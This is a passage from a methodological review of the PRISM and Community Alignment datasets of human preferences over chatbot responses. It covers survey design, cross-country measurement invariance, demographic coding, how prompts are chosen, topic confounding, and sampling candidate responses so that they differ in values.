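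Some preferences also changed with the topic, so a single survey answer can't capture them. Participants rewarded longer responses more, and penalised refusals less, in controversial conversations than in open ones.

The conversations gave very noisy estimates of individuals' preferences. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations into halves and estimated from each half how much the person rewarded features such as length. The two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. A statistical model of the whole sample did find stable differences between people, especially in how much they liked long responses, but a median of six conversations was too few to measure one person's tastes. Bunching of answers near the top of the scale also limits what the survey can measure. In the full survey, 37 people gave the same rating to all seven behaviours that also appeared in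 the conversations.

The weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that people were insincere or don't know what they want. Much of the weakness could come from comparing broad words such as "creative" with a few ratings of similar responses.

The survey also missed some of what people rewarded. Among responses to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, but none of the sliders covered length. Participants' written comments were more informative. Those who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, even when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. The automated rules for detecting these requests missed most of them, so the finding is based on the more explicit ones.

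A team designing a new survey should therefore add concrete questions to the broad ones. The survey could ask how long a typical answer should be, whether the AI should give an opinion on politics, and whether it should mention religion when someone is grieving. It could also make people choose between two good qualities, since most will rate both as important if they can. Users may welcome such questions. In *PRISM-X*, participants viewed personalisation more favourably when it relied on preferences they had stated than on guesses from their demographics or chat history.

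### What Community Alignment records

Community Alignment also gives each participant an identifier, but the profile linked to it is much shorter, with only basic demographics and political orientation. It has no importance ratings, instructions for an ideal AI or self-descriptions, so researchers can't compare the same person's stated and contextual preferences.

The lack of a question about religion is especially limiting because many candidate responses differ in how religious or traditional they are. If a participant chooses a condolence that offers comfort through faith, a researcher can't check whether that person is religious. Zhang and colleagues' earlier survey of 15,000 people doesn't fill this gap, because YouGov recruited its participants separately.

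Community Alignment partly makes up for this with many more choices per person and written reasons for almost half of those choices. PRISM's written comments mostly concern whole conversations, so it can be hard to tell which response someone had in mind. With Community Alignment, a researcher could infer a person's values from some of their choices and reasons, then test the result on the rest. But this can't reveal preferences that the candidate responses didn't let the person express.

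Adding a five-minute survey would have cost Meta little. At the rates it paid, the extra time for all 3,603 participants would have cost $8,400 to $27,000, excluding the labelling company's charges.

### Whether the survey changes the conversations

Every PRISM participant took the survey before talking to the models. Someone who has just written about their core beliefs may be more likely to bring up religion or politics, or to notice when a response conflicts with their values. If so, values would matter more in PRISM's conversations than they do in ordinary use.

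PRISM can't show whether taking the survey first affected what participants talked about, because no group had the conversations first. It does show that instructions affect the choice of topic. Participants were more likely to discuss abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked for something controversial, and recipes, travel or popular culture when free to choose. The survey evidently didn't make everyone talk about values all the time, but a smaller effect is still possible.

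The order of the survey questions could also have affected the answers. Kirk and colleagues showed the importance sliders in a random order, and Chen and colleagues found that a slider's position changed its average rating by at most 1.4 points, with no clear overall effect. The order of the survey's larger parts is less clear. The PRISM paper and its codebook both put the self-description after the importance ratings, but the paper puts the instructions for an ideal AI before the ratings and the codebook puts them after. If participants wrote the instructions first, that may have influenced how they rated the listed behaviours.

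If the whole survey moved to the end, people's stated preferences might reflect the responses they had just seen, and the team would have no profile of anyone who dropped out during the conversations. A better solution is to ask for demographics at the start and randomly assign half the participants to answer the values questions before the conversations and half afterwards. With about 1,400 people, this design would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7.5 percentage points in the share of people who raise a moral or political subject unprompted. Alternatively, the team could run the survey a week or more before the conversations, which should weaken any priming, though some people wouldn't come back.

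## Choosing demographic and value categories that hold across countries

Researchers can compare survey answers from different countries only if the questions mean much the same thing in each, a property statisticians call measurement invariance. Bad translation can undermine it, and so can questions that refer to customs, social groups or political labels that mean something different, or nothing, in another country.

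### What measurement invariance requires

Suppose a team wants to know how religious its participants in Italy and India are. It asks how important God is to them, how often they pray and how often they go to a place of worship, each on a scale from 0 to 10. In the usual statistical model, a person's answer to each question is

answer = intercept + loading × religiosity + noise

The team can't observe religiosity directly. The loading is how much the answer rises when religiosity rises by one unit. The intercept is the predicted answer for someone who scores zero on the religiosity scale, where zero usually means average.

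Many Hindus worship mainly at a shrine in their home, so an Indian participant who is as religious as an Italian one might score two points lower on attendance. If the team averages the three answers, India would then look two thirds of a point less religious than Italy when there is no real difference.

| Level of invariance | What has to be the same in each country | What the team can compare |
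|---|---|---|
| Same structure ("configural") | The same questions go together as signs of the same trait | Only whether the trait has the same components |
| Same loadings ("metric") | A given rise in religiosity raises each answer by the same amount | How strongly religiosity is related to other things, such as choosing a faith-based condolence |
| Same intercepts ("scalar") | Equally religious people give the same answers, apart from noise | Average religiosity |

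Each level also requires the ones above it. In the example, only the intercept for attendance differs, so the team could fairly compare how strongly religiosity affects people's choice of condolence in the two countries, but could not fairly judge which country is more religious.

Ethnicity isn't measured with a scale of several questions, so this model can't test it. But the problem is similar, because two people with the same ethnic label in different countries may have little in common.

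### Ethnicity and religion in participants' own words

Kirk and colleagues let PRISM's participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no ready-made list suits every country. They received 264 differently worded answers for ethnicity and 137 for religion, which they then sorted into groups large enough to analyse.

They first had GPT-4 Turbo sort the answers, but it made errors and relied on stereotypes. For example, it put people who had answered "American" in the white category. Such errors overcount white participants and hide some of the others, which is especially harmful in a dataset built to include more kinds of people.

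Two of the paper's authors then checked the labels independently. For ethnicity they also used the simplified category that many participants had given to Prolific, which made 343 combinations to judge. They agreed on 94% of these and on 96% of the religion strings, and settled the other 25 cases by discussion. These percentages count each distinct answer once, so they aren't the share of participants on whom the coders agreed. Agreement may also be a little high because both coders checked the same machine-made labels.

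When an answer was ambiguous and Prolific had no information, the coders recorded "Prefer not to say". The 86 people in that category may include some who were willing to answer but wrote a nationality.

Another 17 people are in "Other", which holds anyone who didn't fit the seven named groups, so an average for it describes no actual community. When Kirk and colleagues compare PRISM with older datasets, they use a larger category, "Prefer not to say/Other", which makes up 11.5% of participants because it also includes the 68 people of mixed ethnicity.

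Religion raised a different difficulty because some people belong to a religion culturally but don't believe in God. Kirk and colleagues generally assigned anyone who mentioned a religion to that religion, so a participant who wrote "Jewish atheist" would count as Jewish. This is reasonable for studying communities but could mislead a researcher who wants to know whether believers prefer religious advice. Two short questions would separate cultural membership from belief: which religion, if any, a person belongs to, and how important religion is in their life.

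PRISM includes the original descriptions alongside its categories, so other researchers can regroup them, which isn't possible with a dataset that offers only a fixed list.

### Five countries, five meanings of ethnicity

Meta used fixed categories for Community Alignment, with a different list in each country. Zhang and colleagues explain that official data on ethnicity is limited or missing in India, France and Italy, so they used substitutes there.

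| Country | Categories, with shares of all participants | What they hide |
|---|---|---|
| United States | White 50%, Black 12%, Asian 9%, Hispanic or Latino 7%, other 3%, not stated 18% | Differences within broad groups, such as Indian and Chinese Americans |
| Brazil | White 57%, brown or mixed 35%, Black 6%, yellow 1%, Indigenous 0.3%, not stated 1% | Ancestry, because the categories mostly describe colour |
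| France | Non-immigrant 79%, immigrant 21% | The ethnicity of everyone born in France |
| Italy | Italian 88%, foreign national 12% | The origins of immigrants who have become citizens |
| India | Indo-Aryan 64%, Dravidian 26%, other 9% | Caste, religion and tribe |

The French constitution guarantees equality without distinction of origin, race or religion, and a 1978 law forbids collecting data on ethnic origin except in special cases. In 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity could use facts such as place of birth or previous nationality but couldn't be based on ethnicity or race. French statisticians therefore count immigrants instead, defined as people born abroad without French nationality. This puts a Belgian banker in Paris in the same category as a Senegalese cleaner, and the French-born daughter of Algerian parents in the same category as someone whose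 family has lived in Normandy for centuries.

Italy's categories are based on nationality, so a Moroccan who becomes an Italian citizen moves into the majority category, whereas in France an immigrant remains an immigrant after naturalisation. Meta also accepted only native French speakers in France and native Italian speakers in Italy. This makes the immigrants and foreign nationals in Community Alignment unusual, because many people who move to either country grew up speaking another language.

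In India, "Indo-Aryan" and "Dravidian" are language families. A Brahmin professor from Delhi, a Muslim tailor from Lucknow and a Dalit farmworker from Bihar could all be Indo-Aryan, though they may disagree about religion, marriage and authority. India's 2011 census provided better targets because it recorded religion and membership of the Scheduled Castes, the official term for groups that include most Dalits. About 14% of the population was Muslim and 17% belonged to a Scheduled Caste. If the balanced subset of 775 people matched the census on religion, it would include about 110 Muslims, but nobody can check how many it has.

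The same label can also cover different groups in different countries. Brazilians with some African ancestry often describe themselves as brown, while Americans with similar ancestry usually call themselves Black, so pooling the "Black" participants from both countries would combine groups that are defined differently. Matching each country's sample to its own categories is still useful for that country, but "balanced on ethnicity" means something different in each of the five countries.

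### People who don't see themselves as left or right

Community Alignment asked everyone the same question about politics, with five positions from very left-leaning to very right-leaning. Participants could also say that they don't think of themselves in this way, or decline to answer.

| Country | Don't think of themselves this way | Chose a position from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 31% | 51% |
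| France | 30% | 58% |
| India | 27% | 63% |
| United States | 18% | 74% |
| Brazil | 16% | 72% |

These differences can reverse a comparison. Among participants who chose a position, 53% of Italians and 44% of Americans lean left, so Italy's sample looks more left-wing. Among all participants, the figures are 27% for Italy and 33% for the United States, so the American sample looks more left-wing. Both calculations are valid for different questions, but a researcher who silently drops the people without a position may not notice having chosen between them.

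People who reject the left-right labels shouldn't be counted as centrists, because they might be uninterested in politics, distrust every party, or hold strong views that don't fit on a single left-right scale. But dropping them leaves small groups. Only about 47 of the Italian participants lean right, so the group's answers to a yes-or-no question have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

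Even people who accept the labels may use them differently. Being on the left might be mainly about abortion and gender for one person and wages or landownership for another, and the balance of these issues can vary between countries. It would help to ask participants about a few specific issues and which party they voted for. Researchers could then use experts' ratings of the parties to place participants politically, though this wouldn't work for people who don't vote.

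### How Inglehart and Welzel found their dimensions

A team can try to measure values directly instead of relying on labels such as "left" or "Dravidian". Zhang and colleagues did this with the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions in their survey of 15,000 people.

The dimensions come from Ronald Inglehart's factor analysis of national averages from the World Values Survey. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that account for patterns in many answers. If belief in the importance of God, rejection of abortion and strong national pride tend to occur in the same countries, the method places those answers on one dimension. Inglehart and Welzel's *Exploring the Unknown* (2005) reports that two dimensions accounted for more than half of the differences between countries on over 20 questions. The next round of surveys, which added 23 countries, produced the same two dimensions.

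Researchers commonly calculate the scores from ten items, which appear in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values*:

| Traditional versus secular-rational | Survival versus self-expression |
|---|---|
| How important God is in your life | How happy you are |
| Whether abortion is justifiable | Whether homosexuality is justifiable |
| How proud you are of your nationality | Whether most people can be trusted |
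| Whether more respect for authority would be good | Whether you have signed a petition or might do so |
| Whether children should learn obedience and faith, or independence and determination | Whether order and stable prices matter more than free speech and a say in government |

A pattern in national averages may not hold among individuals. If 80% of people in one country sign petitions and 80% trust strangers, while both figures are 20% in another country, then signing petitions and trusting strangers are perfectly correlated across the two countries. Yet within each country, people who sign petitions may be no more trusting than people who don't. A scale combining the two answers would then be sensible for comparing countries but would describe individuals poorly.

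### The dispute over comparability

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested these value scales for measurement invariance in 2016 and concluded that they weren't comparable across the full range of countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes a similar attempt with Hermann Dülmer. Their models didn't converge (the software couldn't find a stable solution), which Rudnev attributes to how differently the questions worked from country to country.

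Welzel and Inglehart replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016) that such tests apply the wrong standard. They see no reason to prioritize patterns among individuals over patterns among countries, which they consider real in their own right. In their view, the best evidence that a scale is valid is that it relates to things outside the survey as theory predicts. Their example was Welzel's related index of emancipative values, which concerns freedom of choice and equal opportunities. They argue that its components can fail to correlate among individuals while national scores still correlate strongly with other features of a society.

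The original dimensions do well by this standard. Inglehart and Welzel used national income, the make-up of the workforce, years of communist rule and cultural heritage to predict where 64 societies, 12 of them new to the surveys, would fall on the two axes. On average, the predicted and actual positions fitted inside a circle covering less than 2% of the map. Scores that reflected only quirks of translation would be unlikely to be this predictable.

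But a strong link to an outside measure doesn't show which part of an index is responsible for it. Sokolov found in 2018 that the index of emancipative values works differently across countries and cultural zones, and that it combines several kinds of values that relate differently to democracy. One part, which Sokolov calls pro-choice values, was comparable across countries. It covers acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Two of these also appear among Inglehart and Welzel's ten items, but on different axes, so Sokolov's result doesn't show that either axis as a whole is comparable.

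Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues defended the index again in *Non-invariance?* (2021). Part of the disagreement is about whether the index is a reflective or a formative measure. In a reflective measure, the answers result from one underlying trait, so they should appear together, as fever and coughing do in flu. In a formative measure, the answers are components of the index and can vary separately, as the prices of rent and bread do in a cost-of-living index. If the values index is formative, weak correlations between the answers are not a problem.

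Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) argue in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that ignoring failures of invariance can substantially distort a study's conclusions, and they give two examples. They also object that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative and doesn't discuss how much harder this makes it to check whether an index is valid.

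Welzel and Inglehart's case is stronger for comparing whole countries and studying how they develop, but the critics' case is stronger for preference datasets. Developers want to know what individuals prefer, and a scale built from national averages may not describe those individuals.

### How much of Community Alignment's argument depends on the dimensions

Zhang and colleagues use the two dimensions mainly to argue that people's preferences differ along them, but that ordinary methods of generating candidate responses provide too little variation for a model to learn those preferences. They don't claim that the dimensions cover all human values. Their argument would hold even if the dimensions weren't comparable across countries, or if "traditional" were a poor name for the difference, as long as the responses differed recognisably and people disagreed about which they liked.

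The positive result depends more on the two broad dimensions. Zhang and colleagues found that negatively correlated sampling made preferences on these dimensions easier to learn, and they acknowledge that this is weaker evidence about other preferences. Someone might care mostly about humour, directness or how a chatbot treats caste, and the method may not make those preferences easier to learn.

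Zhang and colleagues' finding that the five countries' preferences looked alike depends most of all on comparability, because comparing averages requires the same intercepts in each country. A response that sounds traditional in English might sound merely polite in Hindi. If so, an Indian and an American who both chose it would receive the same score for different reasons. Zhang and colleagues did not use the World Values Survey's questions, so the tests by Alemán and Woods can't show whether the prompts in Zhang's study worked the same way in every country.

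The dataset itself depends less on the two dimensions, since Meta's instruction to generate responses with diverse values didn't mention them. They still had some indirect influence, because the team chose the kinds of prompt partly based on where preferences had varied most in the earlier survey.

### Checks before and after collection

The simplest way to make demographic categories hold across countries is to record each trait twice. Participants choose from categories that people in their country use, and the team then adds a common code for comparisons. A French participant might be asked for their own and their parents' countries of birth, and an Indian participant for their religion, caste category and first language. Useful common codes include whether a person or either parent was born abroad, and whether the person feels they belong to a group that faces discrimination in their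 country. The team should release both versions, get local legal advice on sensitive questions, and have two people from each country check the coding.

Even a fluent translator's work needs checking. In back-translation, one person translates a question from English into Hindi, for example, and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. Differences between the two English versions reveal missing or altered words. The method is weaker at finding words that match in a dictionary but have different associations. The word for "authority" might suggest the police in one language and parents in another, yet still be translated back as "authority".

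Cognitive interviews can find these problems. An interviewer asks perhaps 10 or 15 people in each language to answer the draft questions aloud and explain what they had in mind. If several Italians say that "left-leaning" makes them think of a party that no longer exists, the team can rewrite the question before paying thousands of people to answer it.

Anchoring vignettes help when people understand a question but use its scale differently. Respondents rate the same fictional person as well as themselves. For example, they might rate how left-wing or right-wing Anna is, given that she wants lower taxes, less immigration and stricter policing. If Italians typically put Anna at 8 out of 10 and Indians put her at 5, a self-rating of 6 is to Anna's left in Italy and to her right in India. Researchers can then compare people by their position relative to Anna. This works only if people in every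 country picture a similar Anna and judge her by the standard they apply to themselves. People who reject the labels for themselves could still try to rate her, which would help show whether they find the terms unclear or just don't identify with them.

After collecting the data, the team can test invariance statistically. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* gives an introduction to the standard method, multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers fit the same model in every country, then force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts, and check at each step whether the model fits much worse. Exact equality is hard to achieve across dozens of countries, so newer methods allow small differences.

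These tests need several questions about each trait and, as a rough guide, a few hundred people per country. Community Alignment has enough people but only one question about politics. PRISM has enough people only in the United States and the United Kingdom. A team therefore has to include at least three or four questions on each value it wants to compare across countries when it writes the survey. If one question works differently in one country, researchers can drop it or let its intercept vary there. If most of the questions do, they should compare people only within each country.

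## Getting the prompts: participants' own, guided or fixed in advance

If participants write their own prompts, the dataset shows what they want from a chatbot and how they ask for it, but hardly any two people judge the same responses. Prompts fixed in advance let many people judge the same responses, but only on subjects the team chose. A team can also guide participants towards certain kinds of subject while letting them write the prompts. PRISM's participants wrote all their own prompts, most of them with guidance, while Community Alignment combined fixed prompts with participants' own.

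### PRISM's three instructions

Before each conversation, PRISM participants chose one of three conversation types. In an unguided conversation, they could ask for or talk about anything. In a values conversation, they were asked to raise something that was important to them or represented their values, with work, religion, family, relationships, politics and culture as suggested topics. In a controversy conversation, they were asked to raise something that people in their community, culture or country would disagree on. Kirk and colleagues used the two guided types to bring out disagreement and the unguided type as a baseline.

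PRISM participants were meant to hold two conversations of each type, but some lost count, misunderstood the instructions or had technical trouble, so the numbers are uneven. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,113 unguided conversations, 2,460 about values and 2,438 about controversies. At least two of the prompts are fragments of the instructions, apparently pasted into the chat.

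### What people asked about

Kirk and colleagues grouped the 8,011 opening prompts by meaning to find out which subjects came up. A language model turned each prompt into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning. The researchers compressed each list to 20 numbers, then ran an algorithm that looks for dense clusters of at least 80 prompts. It found 22 topics and left about 30% of the prompts unassigned. GPT-4 Turbo named the topics from their typical words and prompts, and the researchers checked the names.

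| Instruction | Topics it made more common | A prompt on one of these topics |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Popular culture, recipes, travel | "Star wars or Star trek?" |
| Values | Relationships, job search, religion and spirituality | "I can't find a job and I don't know what to do." |
| Controversy | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity, the Israel–Palestine conflict, abortion | "Is abortion bad?" |

Every topic except climate change was significantly linked to the type of conversation. PRISM's mix of topics is therefore largely a result of its instructions, and is not a reliable estimate of what people normally ask chatbots.

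The mix also depends on the date. Collection began less than seven weeks after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and 320 opening prompts were about the conflict, more than twice as many as were about immigration. Other prompts were about the death of the actor Matthew Perry or Australia's recent referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. Participants wrote about what was on their minds that month, so the same instructions would produce different subjects a year later.

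### Who asked about what

For each topic, Kirk and colleagues estimated how a participant's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion changed the probability of raising it, holding the type of conversation constant. Of the 638 coefficients for these traits, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance alone. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel than those under 25, and less about relationships and finding a job. Participants born in the United States asked about abortion more often than those born in almost any other region.

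These differences are real but mostly small. Demographics and conversation type together explained on average only 3% of the variation in whether someone raised a topic, and at most 11%. Some effects are also hard to attribute. Participants born in the Middle East raised the Israel–Palestine conflict unusually often, but nearly all of them came from Israel and more than half were Jewish, so the analysis can't separate nationality from religion.

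The researchers also found 273 much smaller groups of prompts with almost the same meaning, each written by at least two people. They measured how mixed each group's writers were in gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region, then compared this with random groups of the same size. In 84% of cases, the writers were at least as mixed as in the random groups. The exceptions included prompts about gun laws, mostly from white Americans, and about Scottish independence, from white participants in the United Kingdom. The groups average fewer than four prompts, so the result is weak evidence about any single group, but it suggests that people from different backgrounds often ask the same questions.

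Close matches between different participants' prompts are still uncommon. The 273 groups average 3.8 prompts each, so they contain about 1,030 prompts, or 13% of the total.

### Different ratings of the same answer

The 14 people who asked "Does God exist?" came from every region and included both religious and non-religious people. One model answered three of them with only the word "yes", which they rated 71, 17 and 17.

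Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in PRISM where different people rated exactly the same response to the same prompt. The highest and lowest ratings were 35 points apart on average. Imprecise use of the slider explains little of this gap. In another 44 cases, one person received identical responses from two or more models, and that person's ratings differed by only 5.8 points on average. However, people usually rated these responses side by side, which made it easy to give matching ratings.

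Many of the 40 cases are greetings. Eight people rated the same friendly reply to "hello" anywhere from 21 to 100. It seems unlikely that they disagreed so deeply about greetings, and part of the gap probably comes from some people rating everything more generously than others. The answers about God illustrate disagreement well, but three ratings are too few to measure it. To learn how opinion divides on a question, a team has to deliberately put it to many people.

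### Community Alignment's prepared prompts

Meta's team did this with prompts from a language model. It chose six kinds of use: writing and editing, finding information, recommendations, life advice, planning, and curiosity about AI itself. It then asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write varied and very specific prompts for each, from a user's point of view. The same model removed garbled prompts and added detail to vague ones. This produced 1,146 English prompts, which professional translators put into the other four languages.

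Zhang and colleagues reused PRISM's values instruction for the prompts that participants wrote themselves, so even these do not reflect ordinary use. Participants had also just seen a series of prepared prompts, which may have given them ideas about what to ask.

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The team generated only 1,146, so the larger figure apparently includes each language version as a separate prompt. Neplenbroek and colleagues found 560 prepared prompts in the English data, which opened 19,981 of the 26,521 English conversations, or about 36 each. If the other languages used a similar number, there would be about 2,800 versions in all, most of them judged by ten or more people. Anyone comparing Brazil with France therefore has to match the Portuguese and French versions of each prompt and check that the candidate responses match too. Participants also write their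 own follow-up messages, so they share prompts only in the opening turn.

Prompts written by a model may differ from what people would ask. One of the prepared prompts reads "I'm a coffee lover, can you recommend some popular cafes in Pondicherry?" Someone who will never visit Pondicherry has little reason to care which answer is better.

### Subjects the prepared prompts leave out

The instruction to the model ruled out prompts about politics, physical health, mental or emotional health, hate speech, misinformation, and human and civil rights. It also excluded child abuse, terrorism and dangerous organisations, and online or offline safety.

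PRISM gives a rough idea of how much these exclusions cover. Ten of its 22 topics fall largely under them: elections, the Israel–Palestine conflict, gender, abortion, economic policy, immigration, the death penalty and euthanasia, health, race, and war. These topics account for 1,844 of PRISM's opening prompts, or 23%. Religion was not excluded, but the exclusion of emotional health seems to rule out "I'm struggling with a loss", the example Zhang and colleagues use to explain why their dataset is needed.

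Participants could still raise any of these subjects in their own prompts and follow-up messages. But other people didn't judge the same responses, so on politics Community Alignment has the same weakness as PRISM. Researchers who use only the shared prompts will probably underestimate how divided people are. Agarwal and colleagues make the broader criticism that both datasets mainly record preferences between generic chatbot responses and don't isolate the cultural values behind those preferences.

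There are reasonable arguments for the exclusions. Everyday requests can also bring out differences in values, as Meta found in its earlier survey of 15,000 people, and some participants would find prompts about abuse or terrorism distressing. Inviting controversy also risks attracting hateful content, although Kirk and colleagues put the toxic share in PRISM, which took that risk, at just 0.06%. A narrower list of exclusions could have kept out abuse and terrorism but allowed politics, health and civil rights, with an option to skip any prompt. The team would then need to record who skipped what, since the people most affected by a subject may be the most likely to avoid it.

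### When different questions look like different tastes

Letting people choose their subjects creates a second problem, confounding. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche subjects, receive answers full of jargon, and also tend to like detailed answers. Technical answers look popular in the data only because the people who receive them are unusual. A reward model trained on these ratings could wrongly learn that everyone likes jargon.

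Confounding can also make groups with identical tastes seem to disagree. Suppose younger and older participants would give the same ratings to the same answers. Model A is excellent on recipes and poor on politics, while model B is mediocre on both. Younger people ask about recipes 80% of the time and politics 20%, and older people do the reverse.

| | Rating on recipes | Rating on politics | Younger people's average | Older people's average | Either group, even mix |
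|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 50 | 74 | 56 | 65 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Younger people seem to prefer A by 14 points, and older people seem to prefer B by four. A researcher might conclude that the age groups want different things from a chatbot, even though they agree about every answer.

If the team gives both groups the same prompts, half about recipes and half about politics, the apparent difference disappears and both groups prefer A by five points. When groups share prompts, any difference between them can't come from the choice of subject. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random assignment of prompts and responses across a representative population the gold standard for this reason.

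With participants' own prompts, a researcher can adjust the results afterwards. The method is to calculate each group's average rating separately for each topic, then combine the averages using the same mix of topics for both groups:

adjusted rating = sum over topics of (topic's share of the common mix × group's average rating on that topic)

With an even mix, this gives 65 for A and 60 for B in both groups, the same as shared prompts would. The adjusted average is less precise, because the few ratings on the less common topic count for more. If each group rated 100 answers from a model, 80 on one topic and 20 on the other, its adjusted average would be only as precise as one from 64 ratings split evenly between the topics.

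### Limits of adjustment

Adjustment works only where the groups' subjects overlap. If no older person asked about recipes, the data would not show how older people rate answers about them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with Anthropic's HH data, in which some participants had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, mostly on different kinds of prompt. They used a version with artificial labels for both aims on every prompt and trained reward models to predict judgements under each aim, varying how often a judge's aim matched the kind of prompt. When the two always matched in the training data, every model was less than 55% accurate on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data included more mismatches. A training method designed to ignore the kind of prompt helped but couldn't make up for a complete lack of overlap.

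Topics are also broad. Under "politics", older people might ask about pensions and younger people about rent, and a model may be better on one than the other. In PRISM, about 30% of opening prompts have no topic. The rest are spread over 22 topics and 21 models, which leaves around 45 ratings on average for each pair of topic and model, or about 22 each from men and women. Kirk and colleagues compared men's and women's ratings within these pairs but warn that many include few people.

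PRISM's design limits the problem because most people held two conversations of each type, so groups can't differ much in how many controversial conversations they had. Demographic groups also differ only modestly in the topics they raise. In the invented example, a gap of five percentage points in how often two groups ask about recipes would shift the apparent difference between models by only 1.5 points. But the distortion could be much larger for a group with a strong interest in one subject, such as PRISM's Israeli participants.

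*PRISM-X* dealt with part of the problem by having all four models answer the same prompt from each participant. This meant no model could benefit from getting easier questions, though groups of participants could still ask different questions.

Neplenbroek and colleagues found a similar overlap between topics and demographics when they studied how earlier conversation affects a chatbot's advice. They placed conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment before questions such as what salary to ask for, and had three language models answer. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged $342, while individual conversations could change the answer by up to $20,000. The conversation's topic predicted the answers better than the user's demographics did, and topic was partly a proxy for demographic group.

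The unadjusted figures are still useful. A developer choosing a chatbot for the older people in the example should pick B, because it is better at what they ask about. A link between questions and tastes can also help in training. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the model trained on everyone's pooled ratings in *PRISM-X* may have learned which answers people tend to like for each kind of prompt, and so served individuals better without information about who they were. A claim that two groups have different preferences should use the adjusted figures.

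### Shared prompts written by participants

A team can get much of the benefit of both approaches by having some participants write prompts and many others judge them. It could collect a few thousand prompts under instructions like PRISM's, remove personal details, and sample from every topic, including politics and health. Later participants would each judge a random selection of these, then spend the rest of the session on their own prompts. The number of people who judge each prompt depends on how precisely the team wants to measure disagreement.

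The shared prompts would then be questions that people chose to ask. The team would still influence which ones were selected, so it should publish its selection rules. Participants would also have to judge some answers on subjects they don't care about. Asking them how relevant each prompt is to them would let researchers check whether people with a stake in a question judge the answers differently from others.

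## Generating candidate responses that differ in values

A diverse group of participants can still produce uninformative data, because people can only reveal preferences among the responses they see. Suppose a model answers "I'm struggling with a loss" with four secular condolences. A devout participant who wanted comfort through faith still has to choose one, and may pick the warmest or the shortest. The dataset then records a preference for warmth or brevity, and recruiting more devout participants wouldn't help. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit.

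Suppose a reward model scores a response as w × (how religious it is) plus a score for its other qualities. The model predicts which of two responses people will choose from the difference between their scores, so if both are equally religious, w cancels out. Any value of w then fits the data equally well, however many people compare the responses.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "measurable preferences" for the ways in which a dataset's candidate responses differ. A team can examine these differences before it pays anyone to judge the responses.

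### Twenty-one models on the survey's prompts

Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models from early 2025 the same everyday prompts they had given the 15,000 people in their survey. The people had chosen among prepared responses, while the models wrote 20 of their own for each prompt.

GPT-4o compared each model's response with the balanced response that people had seen in the survey, and judged which was more secular-rational or which leaned more towards self-expression. It made each comparison twice, with the order swapped, in case it favoured whichever response came first. If the two verdicts conflicted, the researchers used the one to which GPT-4o had given the higher probability. A response scored 1 if it was more secular-rational than the balanced one and 0 if it was more traditional. The same method gave scores for self-expression versus survival, and each model's score was its average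 over the prompts. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' hand labels 80–84% of the time on the first dimension and 88–91% on the second, depending on the language.

In English, nearly all the models' scores were both secular-rational and self-expressive. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' scores shifted towards traditional and survival values. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, neutrality and saving time in Hindi.

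Zhang and colleagues report that the English responses matched only 41% of people's preference scores. They counted a person as matched if that person scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions.

The 41% figure is much less reliable than the finding that the models cluster together. It has the same weaknesses as the survey's main analysis, which leaves only about three choices per dimension for a typical American. Someone who made three random choices on each dimension would score at or above the midpoint on both about 40% of the time. The analysis also leaves out every case where people liked Llama's ordinary response best. The judge almost never declared a tie, so a response only slightly more secular than the balanced one scored a full 1, while a person who chose the balanced response scored 0.5. The figure doesn't mean that chatbots suit 41% of people.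 Even if the models' usual responses are popular, they may still leave a dataset with too little variety.

### Why drawing more responses is inefficient

Most preference datasets use temperature sampling, in which a model writes each candidate response independently. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks less likely words. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses. For example, a higher temperature may change the wording of a secular condolence without making it religious.

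They then checked sets of four responses, the most that participants usually see. On average across models, only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values.

If every prompt were alike, the chance p that a single response is traditional would satisfy

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15

which gives p ≈ 4%. To have a 60% chance of at least one traditional response, a team would need ln(0.4)/ln(0.96), or about 23 draws. For survival values, p is about 8.5%, and a 53% chance would take about nine draws.

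Prompts differ in how likely they are to produce a traditional response, so the actual number of draws needed would be higher. In the extreme case, 15% of prompts would always produce a traditional response and the rest never would, so more draws would not raise the coverage. No participant could compare 23 responses, but a team could generate that many and have software select four that differ.

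### How negatively correlated sampling works

Zhang and colleagues had the model write the candidates together instead:

1. The model receives the user's message with an instruction to write several responses that represent diverse values.
2. It writes them one after another in a single output. Because it can draw on what it has already written, a religious first response makes a second religious one less likely.
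3. Software splits the output and shows the participant separate responses.

Community Alignment also instructed the model to make each response self-contained and not to open by announcing a point of view. The set in each opening turn also includes one ordinary response, which came from a separate instruction to be short but complete.

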